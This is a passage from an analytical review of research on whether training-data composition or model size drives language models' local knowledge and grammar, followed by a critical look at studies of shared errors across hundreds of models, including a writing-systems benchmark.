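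In the 1B local models, the labels lowered perplexity on local news by 0.6 to 1.4 points, about as much as doubling the parameters did. On African news, the 0.5B model with labels had lower perplexity (9.53) than the 1B model without them (10.49). The web address alone worked at least as well as all three labels together. Perhaps the models partly learned each newspaper's style, which would improve their predictions without adding any knowledge of the region.

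Africa also gained the least from size, only 0.5 points. On news from the other three continents, the 1B African model was slightly worse than the 0.5B one (22.5 against 21.8 on European news, for example). A shortage of text is the likely reason. The corpus has about 4 million African articles, compared with 10 million American ones. To supply 41.9 billion tokens without repetition, the African articles would have to average more than 10,000 tokens, far longer than a normal news story. The models must therefore have seen many articles several times, and the larger one probably memorized more of them instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere.

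### A test of local facts

To measure knowledge more directly, Mukherjee and colleagues used two versions of GPT-5.2 to write 800 multiple-choice questions, 200 per continent. Two people checked the answers. In one question, the model has to identify the largest ethnic group in Nigeria. The researchers tuned their global models to follow instructions and compared them with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Meta's chat model of the same size.

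Of the 714 questions that every model answered, the global model with labels got 71.1% right and Llama got 71.7%. Llama had trained on far more text, so a relatively small amount of relevant text seems to have been enough to nearly match it.

This comparison is less controlled than the others because the two models also differ in post-training. The questions also favor the news models, because the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for facts that a model should have learned from such news. They gave the test only to Llama and to models trained on news from all four continents, so it doesn't show how much leaving out African news reduces a model's recall of facts about Africa.

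### One English construction

Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, made a much smaller change to the data. They trained GPT-2 Small (124M parameters) on 100 million tokens of English web text, repeated 20 times. They also trained new copies with 1% of that text replaced by synthetic documents, which included about 3,000 sentences showing one grammatical construction.

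The test was BLiMP, which pairs a grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so chance is 50%. The most striking result was for sentences in which a reflexive pronoun comes before the name it refers to. For example, "It's herself that Anna blamed" is grammatical, but "It's herself that blamed Anna" is not (both examples are invented).

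The added sentences raised the small model's score on this construction from 37.2% to 78.9%. Llama-3 70B, which has more than 500 times as many parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6%. Replacing 1% of the text with random synthetic documents raised the small model's score to only 44.7%, so the gain came mainly from the added sentences. With as few as 30 of these sentences, the model scored 72.3%.

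However, this is one construction in English, and the researchers chose it because the small model did badly on it. They tried the same method on the nine constructions with the lowest scores out of 67. Eight improved, but two of those stayed below chance, and one got slightly worse. These are the four for which they also report Llama's scores:

| Construction | 124M | 124M + examples | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B |
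|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns before the name | 37.2 | 78.9 | 55.0 | 49.6 |
| Words like "ever" after "only" | 20.9 | 69.4 | 61.3 | 63.8 |
| Quantifiers with "there is" | 23.4 | 51.8 | 62.3 | 57.6 |
| Questions about part of a clause used as subject | 40.4 | 52.2 | 56.4 | 49.9 |

On all of BLiMP, Llama-3 70B scored 84.2% and the original small model scored 74.8%. The added examples had little effect on the small model's overall score. The researchers generated these examples from the same sentence patterns that the test uses, so the model may have learned the pattern without learning the grammatical rule behind it.

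The experiment shows that a small model can learn a rare construction from very few examples, and that a large model can fail to learn it even from a huge corpus. The same could well be true of constructions in a dialect. The result is weaker evidence about local facts, because a model has to learn each fact separately, while 30 examples of a construction can teach it a pattern that applies to thousands of sentences.

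### Richer text and different skills

In *Efficiency in Language Model Pre-training*, Paraskeva, van Duijn and colleagues (2026) trained models of 20M, 60M and 180M parameters on each of three English corpora: TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories; BabyLM, a collection meant to resemble what a child hears and reads; and a mixture of texts from many sources. They tested the models at intervals up to 2 billion tokens of training.

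On BLiMP, learning curves were more alike among models trained on the same corpus than among models of the same size. Models trained on the mixture did best from early on, and in several cases a smaller model trained on richer text beat a larger one trained on simpler text. Size helped consistently only with the mixture. It helped less with BabyLM and hardly at all with TinyStories, presumably because a small model can already learn most of what simple stories contain.

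The best corpus can also depend on the skill being tested. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) compared BabyLM text with the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They trained models of 58M to 705M parameters on 10 or 37 million words of each. The BabyLM models scored 6 to 11 points higher on BLiMP, a grammar test, in all 20 matched comparisons. The Britannica models did better in 18 of 20 comparisons on a test of tracking objects as they move between boxes. The two were almost level on a test of basic world knowledge. A developer who chose a regional corpus by grammar scores alone could therefore pick one that is worse for other purposes.

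The study also shows how hard it is to match two corpora. For the same number of words, BabyLM produced 1.37 times as many tokens, partly because its texts are short and need many more markers between them. The researchers repeated some of the 10-million-word runs with the amount of training matched, and the main contrast remained.

*Regional-TinyStories* (Patil, Inamdar and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 20 models of 5M to 157M parameters on children's stories in Hindi, Marathi and Bangla. Whether the training stories were translated or generated by a language model strongly affected the quality of the models' own stories. This is evidence that the kind of training text matters in these languages too. But the study judged stories on qualities such as grammar and creativity, so it didn't test knowledge about India, and it didn't directly compare the effect of the text with that of model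 size.

### Enlarging a model when text is scarce

The clearest experiment on size and the amount of text used Arabic. Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, treated it as if it were a language with little text, and trained models of four sizes on between 25 million and 2 billion tokens, repeated up to 100 times. This is the lowest loss each model reached on new Arabic text, with the differences added:

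| Distinct Arabic text | 150M | 1.43B | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million tokens | 3.37 | 3.09 | 0.28 |
| 2 billion tokens | 2.99 | 2.36 | 0.63 |
| Gain from more text | 0.39 | 0.73 | |

With the small model and the small corpus as the baseline, ten times as much text lowers the loss by 0.39, and almost ten times as many parameters lower it by 0.28. Doing both lowers it by 1.01, much more than the combined 0.67. The larger model gains nearly twice as much from the extra text as the small one does, and the gain from size more than doubles with the extra text. With only 25 million tokens, going from 600M to 1.43B parameters raised the loss from 4.14 to 4.26.

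The study's settings explain some of this limit. When the researchers tuned them separately for each size, the 1.43B model's loss with 200 million tokens fell from 3.09 to 3.00.

But a lower loss brought little improvement on a test of school science questions translated into Arabic, where chance is about 25%. With 200 million tokens, the best score rose only from 31.1% at 150M parameters to 33.6% at 1.43B. With 2 billion tokens, the 1.43B model reached 41.0%.

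An earlier study, *Training Bilingual LMs with Data Constraints in the Targeted Language* (Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2024), mixed a small amount of German with a large amount of English and found a similar limit in somewhat larger models. With 250 million tokens of German, a 2.7B model did little better than a 1.3B one, and slightly worse when German made up 5% of training. With 1 billion tokens of German, the gain from size was about twice as large. About 40 languages in mC4, the multilingual web corpus the study used, have less text than that.

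The slightly worse result came from overfitting, which means that a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. The 2.7B model was already overfitting a quarter of the way through its training. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this in more than 2,000 runs with models of 101M to 805M parameters, using German, French and Swahili as well as specialized English text. Larger models overfitted sooner, but they still reached a lower loss before that happened. Their scaling law includes both effects:

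L = E + C/N^β + B·N^δ/D^α + γh

N is the number of parameters, h is the share of the scarce language, and D is the effective amount of text, in which each repetition of the scarce text counts for less. The other letters are fitted constants. The second term falls as the model grows. The third term rises with N, so the same shortage of text hurts a larger model's performance more.

The two effects are compatible if developers lower the share of scarce text as models grow. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share was 9.5% for a 101M-parameter model but 1.9% for a 539M-parameter model, which trained on more text in total. If the share stayed fixed, the larger model would go through the German text too many times. Sedova and colleagues found that a model can benefit from 15 to 20 passes through scarce text if the rest of the training text is new. Earlier research on repeating an entire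 corpus had suggested a limit of about four passes.

### Adding text in another language

A developer who can't find more local text can add text in a language that has plenty. When Jeha and colleagues added English to the 200 million tokens of Arabic, a 600M model reached a lower Arabic loss (2.87) than a 1.43B model trained on Arabic alone with tuned settings (3.00). Adding English therefore helped the 600M model more than making it 2.4 times larger would have. English made no difference at 150M but helped more as models grew, and the best share of Arabic fell from 33% at 380M to 10% at 1.43B.

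The 1.43B model with added English scored 40.0% on the science questions, or 41.4% with tuned settings, about as well as the same model trained on ten times as much Arabic. The researchers estimate that adding English improved results on this test as much as having 8 times as much Arabic text would, but improved loss only as much as having about 3 times as much. Their explanation is that English keeps the model from overfitting and supplies knowledge that the Arabic text lacks.

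The test of that knowledge was originally in English and covers school science, which English websites explain thoroughly. English would add much less to a model's knowledge of an Egyptian town. Saito and colleagues similarly found that knowledge of academic subjects carried over from English to Japanese, but facts about Japan mostly did not. The runs with English also used more computation. At 1.43B parameters, they covered up to 97 billion tokens in total, compared with 20 billion for Arabic alone. But more passes through the Arabic wouldn't have lowered the Arabic-only model's loss, since with the untuned settings it was lowest after seven passes.

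The choice of the second language matters too. Seto and colleagues added a higher-quality selection of English educational pages instead of ordinary English web text. This improved results in German, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, which are all related to English, but not in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. For Japanese, adding Chinese worked better than adding English. Chinese and Japanese aren't related, but they share many written characters, which fits the finding by Longpre and colleagues that training on one language helps more with another when the two share a script. These tests were all translated, so they too measure general knowledge.

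### Do these results hold for much larger models?

The largest models today have hundreds of times as many parameters as the ones in these experiments, but some properties of small models predict those of larger ones. In *MiniLingua*, Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues (2025) fitted a scaling law to three models of 30M to 110M parameters, and its prediction agreed well with the training loss of their 1B model for 13 European languages. The 1B model was roughly ten times the size of the largest of the three and was trained on the same mix of languages.

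Predictions get harder when the amount of scarce text varies too. Sedova and colleagues fitted their law to the smaller models and used it to predict the German loss of the largest. The law explained 65% of the variation, compared with 95% when they used it to predict later training for models of the same size. That jump in model size was much smaller than the jump from 1B parameters to a leading commercial model.

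The best mixture also changes with model size, as the falling share of Arabic shows, so developers shouldn't assume that the proportions that work at 1B will work at other sizes. Many small models also score so close to chance on factual tests that their scores can't show what they would learn from local text.

The effect of data composition could plausibly shrink or grow in larger models. It might shrink because larger models learn more from a few mentions of a fact, and because their larger corpora contain at least some text about almost everywhere. No developer of a large general model would leave out all African news, for example. But the effect might also grow, since the Arabic experiment suggests that larger models gain more from additional local text, and the Basque study found the same for local trivia with 8B and 70B models.

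Some controlled experiments use models larger than 1B parameters. Longpre and colleagues trained models from 10M to 8B parameters, and their scaling law predicted runs outside the fitted data considerably better than earlier laws did, but they measured loss, not local knowledge. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found in controlled experiments that the composition of the data determined which phases a model went through as it learned to compare things. The same phases appeared in OLMo-2 models of up to 32B. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the stages of training, using models of up to 12B. These studies suggest that small and large models learn in similar ways. But the larger models weren't trained with and without particular text, so these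 studies can't show whether composition matters as much at that size.

Comparisons of larger, finished models are consistent with the small experiments. On *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a test of facts about Korea, the Korean model HCX SEED-14B scores 32.6 and Llama 3.1 70B scores 15.7. A Korean model with only 2.1B parameters scores 15.3, higher than Qwen 3 32B at 10.6. The gaps are large, but the models differ in training methods as well as data.

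A direct test would be to train 70B models with and without a region's text. Training compute grows with parameters times tokens, so a 70B model with the same number of tokens per parameter as the 1B news models would need about 4,900 (70 × 70) times as much compute. Mukherjee and colleagues trained each 1B model in five days on four A100 graphics processors. At that rate, a single 70B run would take about 270 years on one A100, and the test would need at least two runs.

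## How often 350 models give the same wrong answer

Because training runs like that cost so much, some researchers look for indirect evidence in the mistakes of finished models. The argument is that if models from different companies give the same wrong answers, they probably learned them from the same text, so training data shapes their answers rather than size. The largest study of shared mistakes found that they are very common. But it didn't measure training data, and size and accuracy both help predict which models share errors.

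### Why plain agreement misleads

The simplest way to compare two models is to count how often they choose the same answer. This mostly reflects accuracy, because two models agree whenever both are right, and accurate models are both right more often. If their mistakes are unrelated, two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of the questions, compared with 25% for two models that are each right half the time.

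Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided this by measuring error agreement, which counts only the questions that both models got wrong. Here is an invented example with ten questions and four options each:

| Question | Correct answer | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | (various) | right | right |
| 6 | B | B | C |
| 7 | D | A | D |
| 8 | A | C | C |
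| 9 | C | B | B |
| 10 | B | A | D |

The models give the same answer to seven of the ten questions, so their plain agreement is 70%, but on five of these they agree because both are right. Both are wrong on questions 8, 9 and 10, and they give the same wrong answer on two of them, so their error agreement is 2/3, or 67%. If each had picked at random from the three wrong options, we would expect 1/3. Two matches out of three could easily be luck, so the measure needs thousands of questions.

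### Two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues used data from two public leaderboards, both of which use versions of the academic test MMLU. The one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, ranks open-weight models. Stanford's HELM also covers proprietary models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
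| Options per question | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 4 |
| Error agreement expected by chance | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Average error agreement | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Pairs of models above chance | 100% | 97.5% |

A question with k options has k − 1 wrong ones, so two wrong answers chosen at random match with probability 1/(k − 1). With ten options, that is 1/9, or 0.111, and the questions with fewer options raise the Hugging Face average to 0.127. The results of 0.423 on Hugging Face and 0.60 on HELM are similar after allowing for chance. The models reach 34% of the possible agreement above chance on Hugging Face and 40% on HELM.

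Some pairs of models make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of those (99.87%). The researchers found no public statement of any link between the two models, but it is hard to believe that two separately trained models would match so closely.

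They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with ratings they had made themselves. The models' errors were strongly correlated here too, at about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings, though. If a person rates a résumé too low, every model that rates it correctly will seem to make the same error.

### Some wrong answers are more tempting

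The chance levels are correct only if all the wrong options are equally attractive, which is rarely true of exam questions. Suppose models that get a question wrong choose one option 70% of the time, another 20% and the last 10% (invented numbers). Two such models would choose the same wrong option with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, even if they had no training text in common. That is close to the HELM average.

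Models can also share errors because they tend to pick certain answer letters, as Luciole-1B did in the test on the regions of France. Two weak models that both default to option B would often give the same wrong answer without having learned the same false fact. Ali (2026) compared 24 models in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* and found that letter preference was the largest common pattern in their errors apart from overall skill. However, this pattern depended on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, so it probably explains little of the agreement among stronger models.

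*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) replaced the flat chance level with one that keeps each model's own distribution of wrong answers. All four models it tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, got the same six of 46 hard science questions wrong. The errors seemed to be partly shared between the companies' models, but the sample was too small for firm conclusions. The study lists shared pretraining biases, shared misconceptions and faulty questions as possible causes, but error agreement alone doesn't show which of these caused the errors.

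In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models on ten tests. For each pair, they estimated how often the two models would give the same wrong answer by chance, based on the wrong answers that the other 36 models gave to the same questions. This accounts for wrong options that tempt many models, but it also discounts any mistake that all the models share. The method can therefore show which pairs are unusually alike, but not whether models in general are too alike.

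They then measured how similarly two models write by compressing the models' answers to unrelated prompts, and checking how much smaller the result was when the answers were compressed together rather than separately. Pairs that wrote less alike tended to share fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, although the link was modest (an average correlation of −0.22, after allowing for capability and similarity of meaning). Although the models came from 20 providers, they wrote much alike. Tieman and Markou suspect this is because training data, architectures and training methods have converged, and possibly because models learn from each other's output, but they didn't test any of these causes.

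### What predicts shared errors

To find out why some pairs agree more than others, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 60,726 pairs of Hugging Face models and another to the 2,485 HELM pairs. These are the main coefficients:

| Predictor | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.398 | 0.602 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | not included |
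| Difference in size | −0.022 | not included |
| Size of each model | +0.001 | not included |
| Accuracy of each model | +0.014, +0.013 | +0.055, +0.054 |
| Product of the two accuracies | +0.023 | +0.026 |
| R² | 0.34 | 0.61 |

The starting value is the predicted agreement between two average models from different companies and, for Hugging Face models, with different architectures. If the two models share a company and an architecture, predicted agreement rises from 0.398 to 0.540. Size and accuracy are in standard deviations, so a size difference one standard deviation above average lowers predicted agreement by about 0.02.

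Because of the product term, the effect of one model's accuracy depends on the other's. If both models are one standard deviation above average, the prediction rises by 0.014 + 0.013 + 0.023 = 0.05 on Hugging Face and by about 0.14 on HELM. If both are one standard deviation below average, it falls by 0.08 on HELM but by less than 0.01 on Hugging Face. If one is a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, it falls by about 0.02 on Hugging Face. Shared errors there therefore seem to depend partly on how similar the two models' accuracies are, not only on how high they are.

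The Hugging Face regression explains 34% of the variation between pairs (R² = 0.34), compared with 61% on HELM and 42% for the résumé ratings. Training data could account for some of the rest, but so could post-training, or fine-tuned models with a common ancestor that the regression doesn't identify. R² measures only how much of the variation the predictors explain, and they don't explain why average agreement is so high. On Hugging Face, two models from different companies and with different architectures already agree three times as often as the flat chance level.

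### Company and architecture as stand-ins for data

Training data was not one of the predictors, and most of the companies don't disclose enough about their data to include it. Company and architecture may partly stand in for training data, because a company usually reuses much of its text from one model to the next.

Architecture is an especially loose label on Hugging Face, where it is the name of the software class that runs the model, such as "Qwen2ForCausalLM". The sample came from the leaderboard's 500 most accurate models, many of which are tuned or merged versions of a few base models. At least 40 have the Qwen2 label and exactly 14.77 billion parameters, the same as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, and are probably variants of it. Such models share both the original pretraining text and the parameters they began with, so their common errors can't show which of the two matters. Falcon3 and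 an early DeepSeek model have the same label as Meta's Llama, although different companies trained them.

This also affects the result for size. Models with the same label and the same size often come from the same base model, and the regression has no separate term for common ancestry, so the coefficient for size difference may partly measure it.

Even so, the study doesn't support the phrase "rather than size". Models of similar size share more errors, and so do more accurate models, which tend to be larger. The coefficient for each model's own size is close to zero only when accuracy is held fixed, which removes much of the effect size might have. If extra parameters make a model more accurate, and accuracy makes its errors more typical, that effect will appear in the coefficient for accuracy instead.

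Shared text might explain why more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, since the best models have probably all read most of the useful public web. But this could also happen without shared text. Two weak models that guess among three wrong options will agree a third of the time, while two stronger models that can rule out the same two options but still choose the third will always agree. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to being right. Shared errors are therefore weak evidence of shared data, and the same problem applies to *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), which looked at the errors of four models on 300 writing systems.

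### A measure that uses probabilities

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* with a different measure, CAPA. It uses the probability a model gives to every option, not just its top choice. This matters when a model is undecided. If one model gives option A 51% and option B 49%, and another does the reverse, their top choices differ even though their probabilities are almost the same.

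For each question, the researchers multiplied the two models' probabilities for each option and added up the results. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs. They compared it with c_exp, the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are equally good:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two models each give the correct option a probability of 60% on average, and every question has four options. Unrelated models would agree on the correct option with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and on a wrong one with probability 0.4 × 0.4 / 3 = 0.053, so the expected agreement, c_exp, is 0.413. If the observed agreement is 0.50, CAPA is 0.087 / 0.587, or about 0.15. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than expected, and 1 is the maximum.

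Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both of their tests, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. It was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. But c_exp treats all wrong options as equally likely, so tempting wrong options could raise CAPA as well as error agreement.

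The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models than among base models, perhaps because developers tune on similar sets of instructions. The researchers also made a small comparison of architecture and family. Falcon Mamba is a 7B model that doesn't use the transformer design of nearly all other language models. They compared it with a Falcon transformer from the same maker and with Llama and Mistral transformers of similar accuracy:

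| CAPA | Base models | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama, Mistral | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.07, 0.06 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama, Mistral | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.17, 0.16 |

Among the base models, the two Falcons are the most alike despite their different architectures. Goel and colleagues suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. This is some of the better evidence for the data explanation, though it comes from one pair of models and the similarity values are close to zero. After instruction tuning, the Falcon transformer is more like Llama and Mistral than Falcon Mamba. If data explains this, the tuning data is a more likely cause than the pretraining text.

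### Shared datasets, algorithms and base models

For *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained their own models, so they knew what the models had in common. In one experiment, they trained different algorithms on the same data to predict Californian house prices. The errors of every pair of algorithms were positively correlated, and three of the algorithms had correlations above 0.7 with each other.

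The results were less uniform for small models trained to recognize objects in the same set of photographs. Two convolutional networks, a type of model designed for images, made very similar errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of the other models. Whether models failed on the same examples therefore depended on the algorithm as well as the training data.

Li and colleagues also tuned eight language models of 2B to 8B parameters to label the same financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Correlated errors were more widespread among these models than among the image models. Li and colleagues attribute this to language models having similar architectures, but overlapping pretraining text could explain it equally well. They didn't train the same models on different datasets, so they can't show how much of any correlation came from sharing a dataset.

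In their last experiment, they tuned the same base models for several tasks. Base models that did badly on one task tended to do badly on the others, which shows that a base model's weaknesses carry over. But the experiment compared average error rates, not individual answers. The photograph and news experiments looked at individual examples but recorded only whether each model was wrong, so two models that gave different wrong labels counted as making the same error.

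### Newer studies and a test in Spanish

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models of 1.7B to 405B parameters on true and false statements. A simple classifier read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between errors on false statements was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. The correlation was therefore higher within a family, where training data and design are similar, but most of it remained across families.

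None of these studies shows how often models give the same wrong answer about local knowledge in other languages. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. They gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions in Spanish and report that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

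That is much higher than the 60% on HELM, but the two numbers may not be comparable. The paper doesn't explain the calculation. If the calculation takes the share of wrong models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model got wrong would count as 100%.

Models can also fail together for different reasons on different questions. One of the hardest questions was about a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data, the kind of shared gap the data explanation predicts. Others referred to a document the models never received, or had "none of the above" as the correct answer, and models might fail those together whatever their training data.

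Manrique and colleagues also found that models grouped by ability more than by maker. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they measured raw agreement across all questions, so strong models would group together simply because they are usually right. *SWORD* (2026) compared which factual statements models got right in several languages. When the researchers distorted the statements, Llama 3.1 had much less in common with other models in Korean and Japanese than in English, but this may only mean that Llama was less accurate in those languages.

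Applying the leaderboard results to regional languages is therefore an inference. Shared errors could be more common there, because many models have the same gaps and may rely on the same few sources. Models as a group scored below chance on some exam questions from Ghana and Nigeria, which would fit that explanation, although mistranslations and wrong answer keys could have the same effect. Errors could also be less alike, since a model with no information about a place may answer at random.

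Researchers could check this with existing answers. For example, the 32 open-weight models in the test on the regions of France all answered the same 3,132 questions. If gaps in the training data cause the errors, models trained on similar data should share more wrong answers than equally accurate models trained on different data. The makers of Lucie and Luciole describe their training data openly, so at least part of this comparison is possible.

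## Four models on 300 writing systems: do shared errors prove shared data?

Most researchers who have measured shared errors leave the cause open. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (June 2026), however, Hiroki Fukui asked four models about 300 writing systems and concluded that their shared errors come from shared training data. The models get the same items wrong far more often than chance would predict, but the study can't show why, and some of the supposed errors are probably correct answers.

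### Ten questions about each script

The 300 systems range from the Latin alphabet to Morse code and Chinese knot records. For each one, Fukui asked ten yes-or-no questions, which makes 3,000 items. Two are about direction (left to right, right to left). The others ask whether the system:

- represents sounds
- has signs for whole words
- has more than 200 signs
- began as pictures
- uses diacritics (marks added to letters)
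- has consonants with a built-in vowel
- arose independently
- is used for religion

The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 (74.5% correct), GPT-4o (79.4%), DeepSeek-V3 (81.2%) and xAI's Grok-3-mini (81.5%). All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 items.

All four models answered that consonants in Wancho, a script from India that dates from 2001, have a built-in vowel, as they do in the script used for Hindi. According to the answer key, Wancho's consonants don't. The models also all answered that hiragana, a Japanese script, uses diacritics, which is wrong according to the key. Their answer is defensible, because hiragana turns "ka" (か) into "ga" (が) by adding two small strokes.

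A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that both get it wrong always give the same answer. The error agreement that Kim and colleagues measured would therefore be 100% for every pair of models on this test. That leaves the question of why the models fail on the same items.

### What the 0.937 refers to

Fukui's main figures are rank correlations between pairs of models. For each model and feature, Fukui calculates a false-positive rate (how often the model answers yes when the answer key has no) and a false-negative rate (the reverse). Fukui then subtracts the rate expected from random guessing with the same share of yes answers as the key. Finally, Fukui ranks the ten features by the result for each model and compares the rankings of each pair of models.

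Across the six pairs of models, the average correlation is 0.907 for false positives and 0.937 for false negatives. The 0.937 measures how similarly the models rank ten features, not how often they fail on the same items. When Fukui compared the models' accuracy on each of the 300 scripts, the correlations were only 0.37 to 0.58.

The baseline also inflates the rank correlations, because it is the same for every model. Here is an invented example with two features:

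| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts that have the feature | 10% | 80% |
| Baseline false-negative rate | 90% | 20% |
| Model X, false-negative rate | 10% | 20% |
| Model Y, false-negative rate | 20% | 10% |
| Model X minus baseline | −80 | 0 |
| Model Y minus baseline | −70 | −10 |

Model X does worse on feature B and model Y on feature A, so their rankings are opposite. After the subtraction, A ranks below B for both models, and they seem to agree perfectly. Fukui reports that the raw error rates agree less than the adjusted ones. The 172 shared errors don't have this problem, so they are the better evidence.

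### From shared errors to shared text

The argument has four steps:

1. Four companies built the models, with different architectures and training methods.
2. The models make the same errors anyway.
3. What they have in common is text from the web.
4. The text therefore causes the errors.

The first and third steps are less certain than they look. Of the four models, only DeepSeek-V3 has a publicly known size, and Fukui could not compare the companies' designs in detail. Fukui also did not compare the models' training text, and chose models from four companies partly to make shared training data less likely.

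The last step works only if nothing else could have caused the same errors. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues made a similar leap when they inferred gaps in the training data from the stable order of the French regions.

### How many shared errors to expect

If each model got 15% of the items wrong and the errors were unrelated, all four would fail on 0.15⁴ × 3,000 items, or about 1.5. The actual error rates were higher:

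0.255 × 0.206 × 0.185 × 0.188 × 3,000 ≈ 5.5

The 172 shared errors are about 31 times as many, so they can't be a coincidence.

But this calculation treats all the items as equally hard. On average, the models got 48% of the religion items wrong, but only 9% of the items on whether a system represents sounds. Doing the calculation separately for each feature raises the expected total to about 20, with 16 of those from religion.

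Items about the same feature also differ in difficulty. If 200 of the 3,000 items were misleading and each model independently got 96% of them wrong, all four would fail on 0.96⁴ × 200 items, or about 170. If each model made the rest of its errors at random on the other 2,800 items, all four would also fail on one or two of those. The total would be about 171, almost exactly what Fukui found.

A small set of misleading questions could therefore produce the whole result. The calculation doesn't show why these questions are misleading. Websites might repeat a false claim about a script, the question might be ambiguous, or the answer key might be wrong.

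### Ambiguous questions and a doubtful key

Religion accounts for 75 of the 172 shared errors. In all 75 cases, the models answered yes and the correct answer in the key is no. Fukui defends the key by saying that scripts such as Manchu and Mongolian are not *primarily* religious, but the question wasn't about primary use. Fukui concedes that people used both scripts extensively to copy Buddhist scriptures, and that another expert could reasonably have marked them yes.

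Excluding religion leaves 97 shared errors, while the feature-by-feature calculation predicts only about 4. Nearly two-thirds of the 97 concern diacritics, direction or origins in pictures, and some of these are doubtful as well. The answer key lists Arabic as having no diacritics, although it has optional vowel marks. It also lists Mongolian as running from left to right, although its lines run down the page and only the columns go from left to right. Fukui recommends that specialists recheck these features.

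The 172 items are only 5.7% of the total, so a fairly small number of mistakes in the answer key could account for a large part of them. Two people coded a sample of 40 scripts, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.877, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They would have disagreed on about 6% of the answers if yes and no were equally common, and on fewer if one were much more common. Claude helped to code the database, which might have tilted the key toward Claude's own answers, but Claude Haiku had the lowest score of the four models.

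Other tests have the same problem. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, all four models got the same six science questions wrong. On one of them, every model chose D, but the official answer is B. This could be a shared misconception or a mistake in the answer key.

Some evidence suggests that difficult items don't fully explain shared errors. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared how models sort texts into categories. On one task, an average of 52% of the texts that either of two generative models got wrong were wrong for both, compared with about 13% if their errors were unrelated. The overlap was only 24 to 27% between the generative models and RoBERTa, an older kind of model that learns the categories from labeled examples. All the models sorted the same texts, so difficulty alone can't explain the gap. However, RoBERTa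 may have picked up the human coders' conventions from the examples, while the generative models had to guess them.

### Similar tuning, copied answers and similar ability

Post-training could also lead models to make the same errors. If companies reward similar kinds of answers, their models might all tend to say yes when unsure. Of the 172 shared errors, 137 are wrong yeses, but 75 of these concern religion, and the remaining 62 wrong yeses and 35 wrong noes are harder to interpret. Fukui compares them with an even split, which would be the right comparison only if yes and no were equally common in the answer key. Claude Haiku also tended to say no when unsure about left-to-right writing, so the models don't all lean toward yes.

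Models may also learn from each other. A company can train its model on another model's answers, or on web pages that a chatbot wrote. An error could then start in one model and spread to the rest, even if few people had ever made it. Data would still be the cause, but Fukui traces the errors to centuries of writing by outsiders about colonized peoples, not to text from other models.

Similar ability could also explain the shared errors. The four models score within 7 points of each other, so they may be accurate on the same well-documented scripts and give the same plausible answers about the rest. For example, many Indian scripts have consonants with a built-in vowel. A model trained on text about those scripts but none about Wancho will probably answer that Wancho has them too, so all four models could make this error even if no document contains it.

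*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested the common sense of 12 models. The weaker open-weight models failed on largely the same items, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the least like the others. The paper attributes this pattern to both ability and training.

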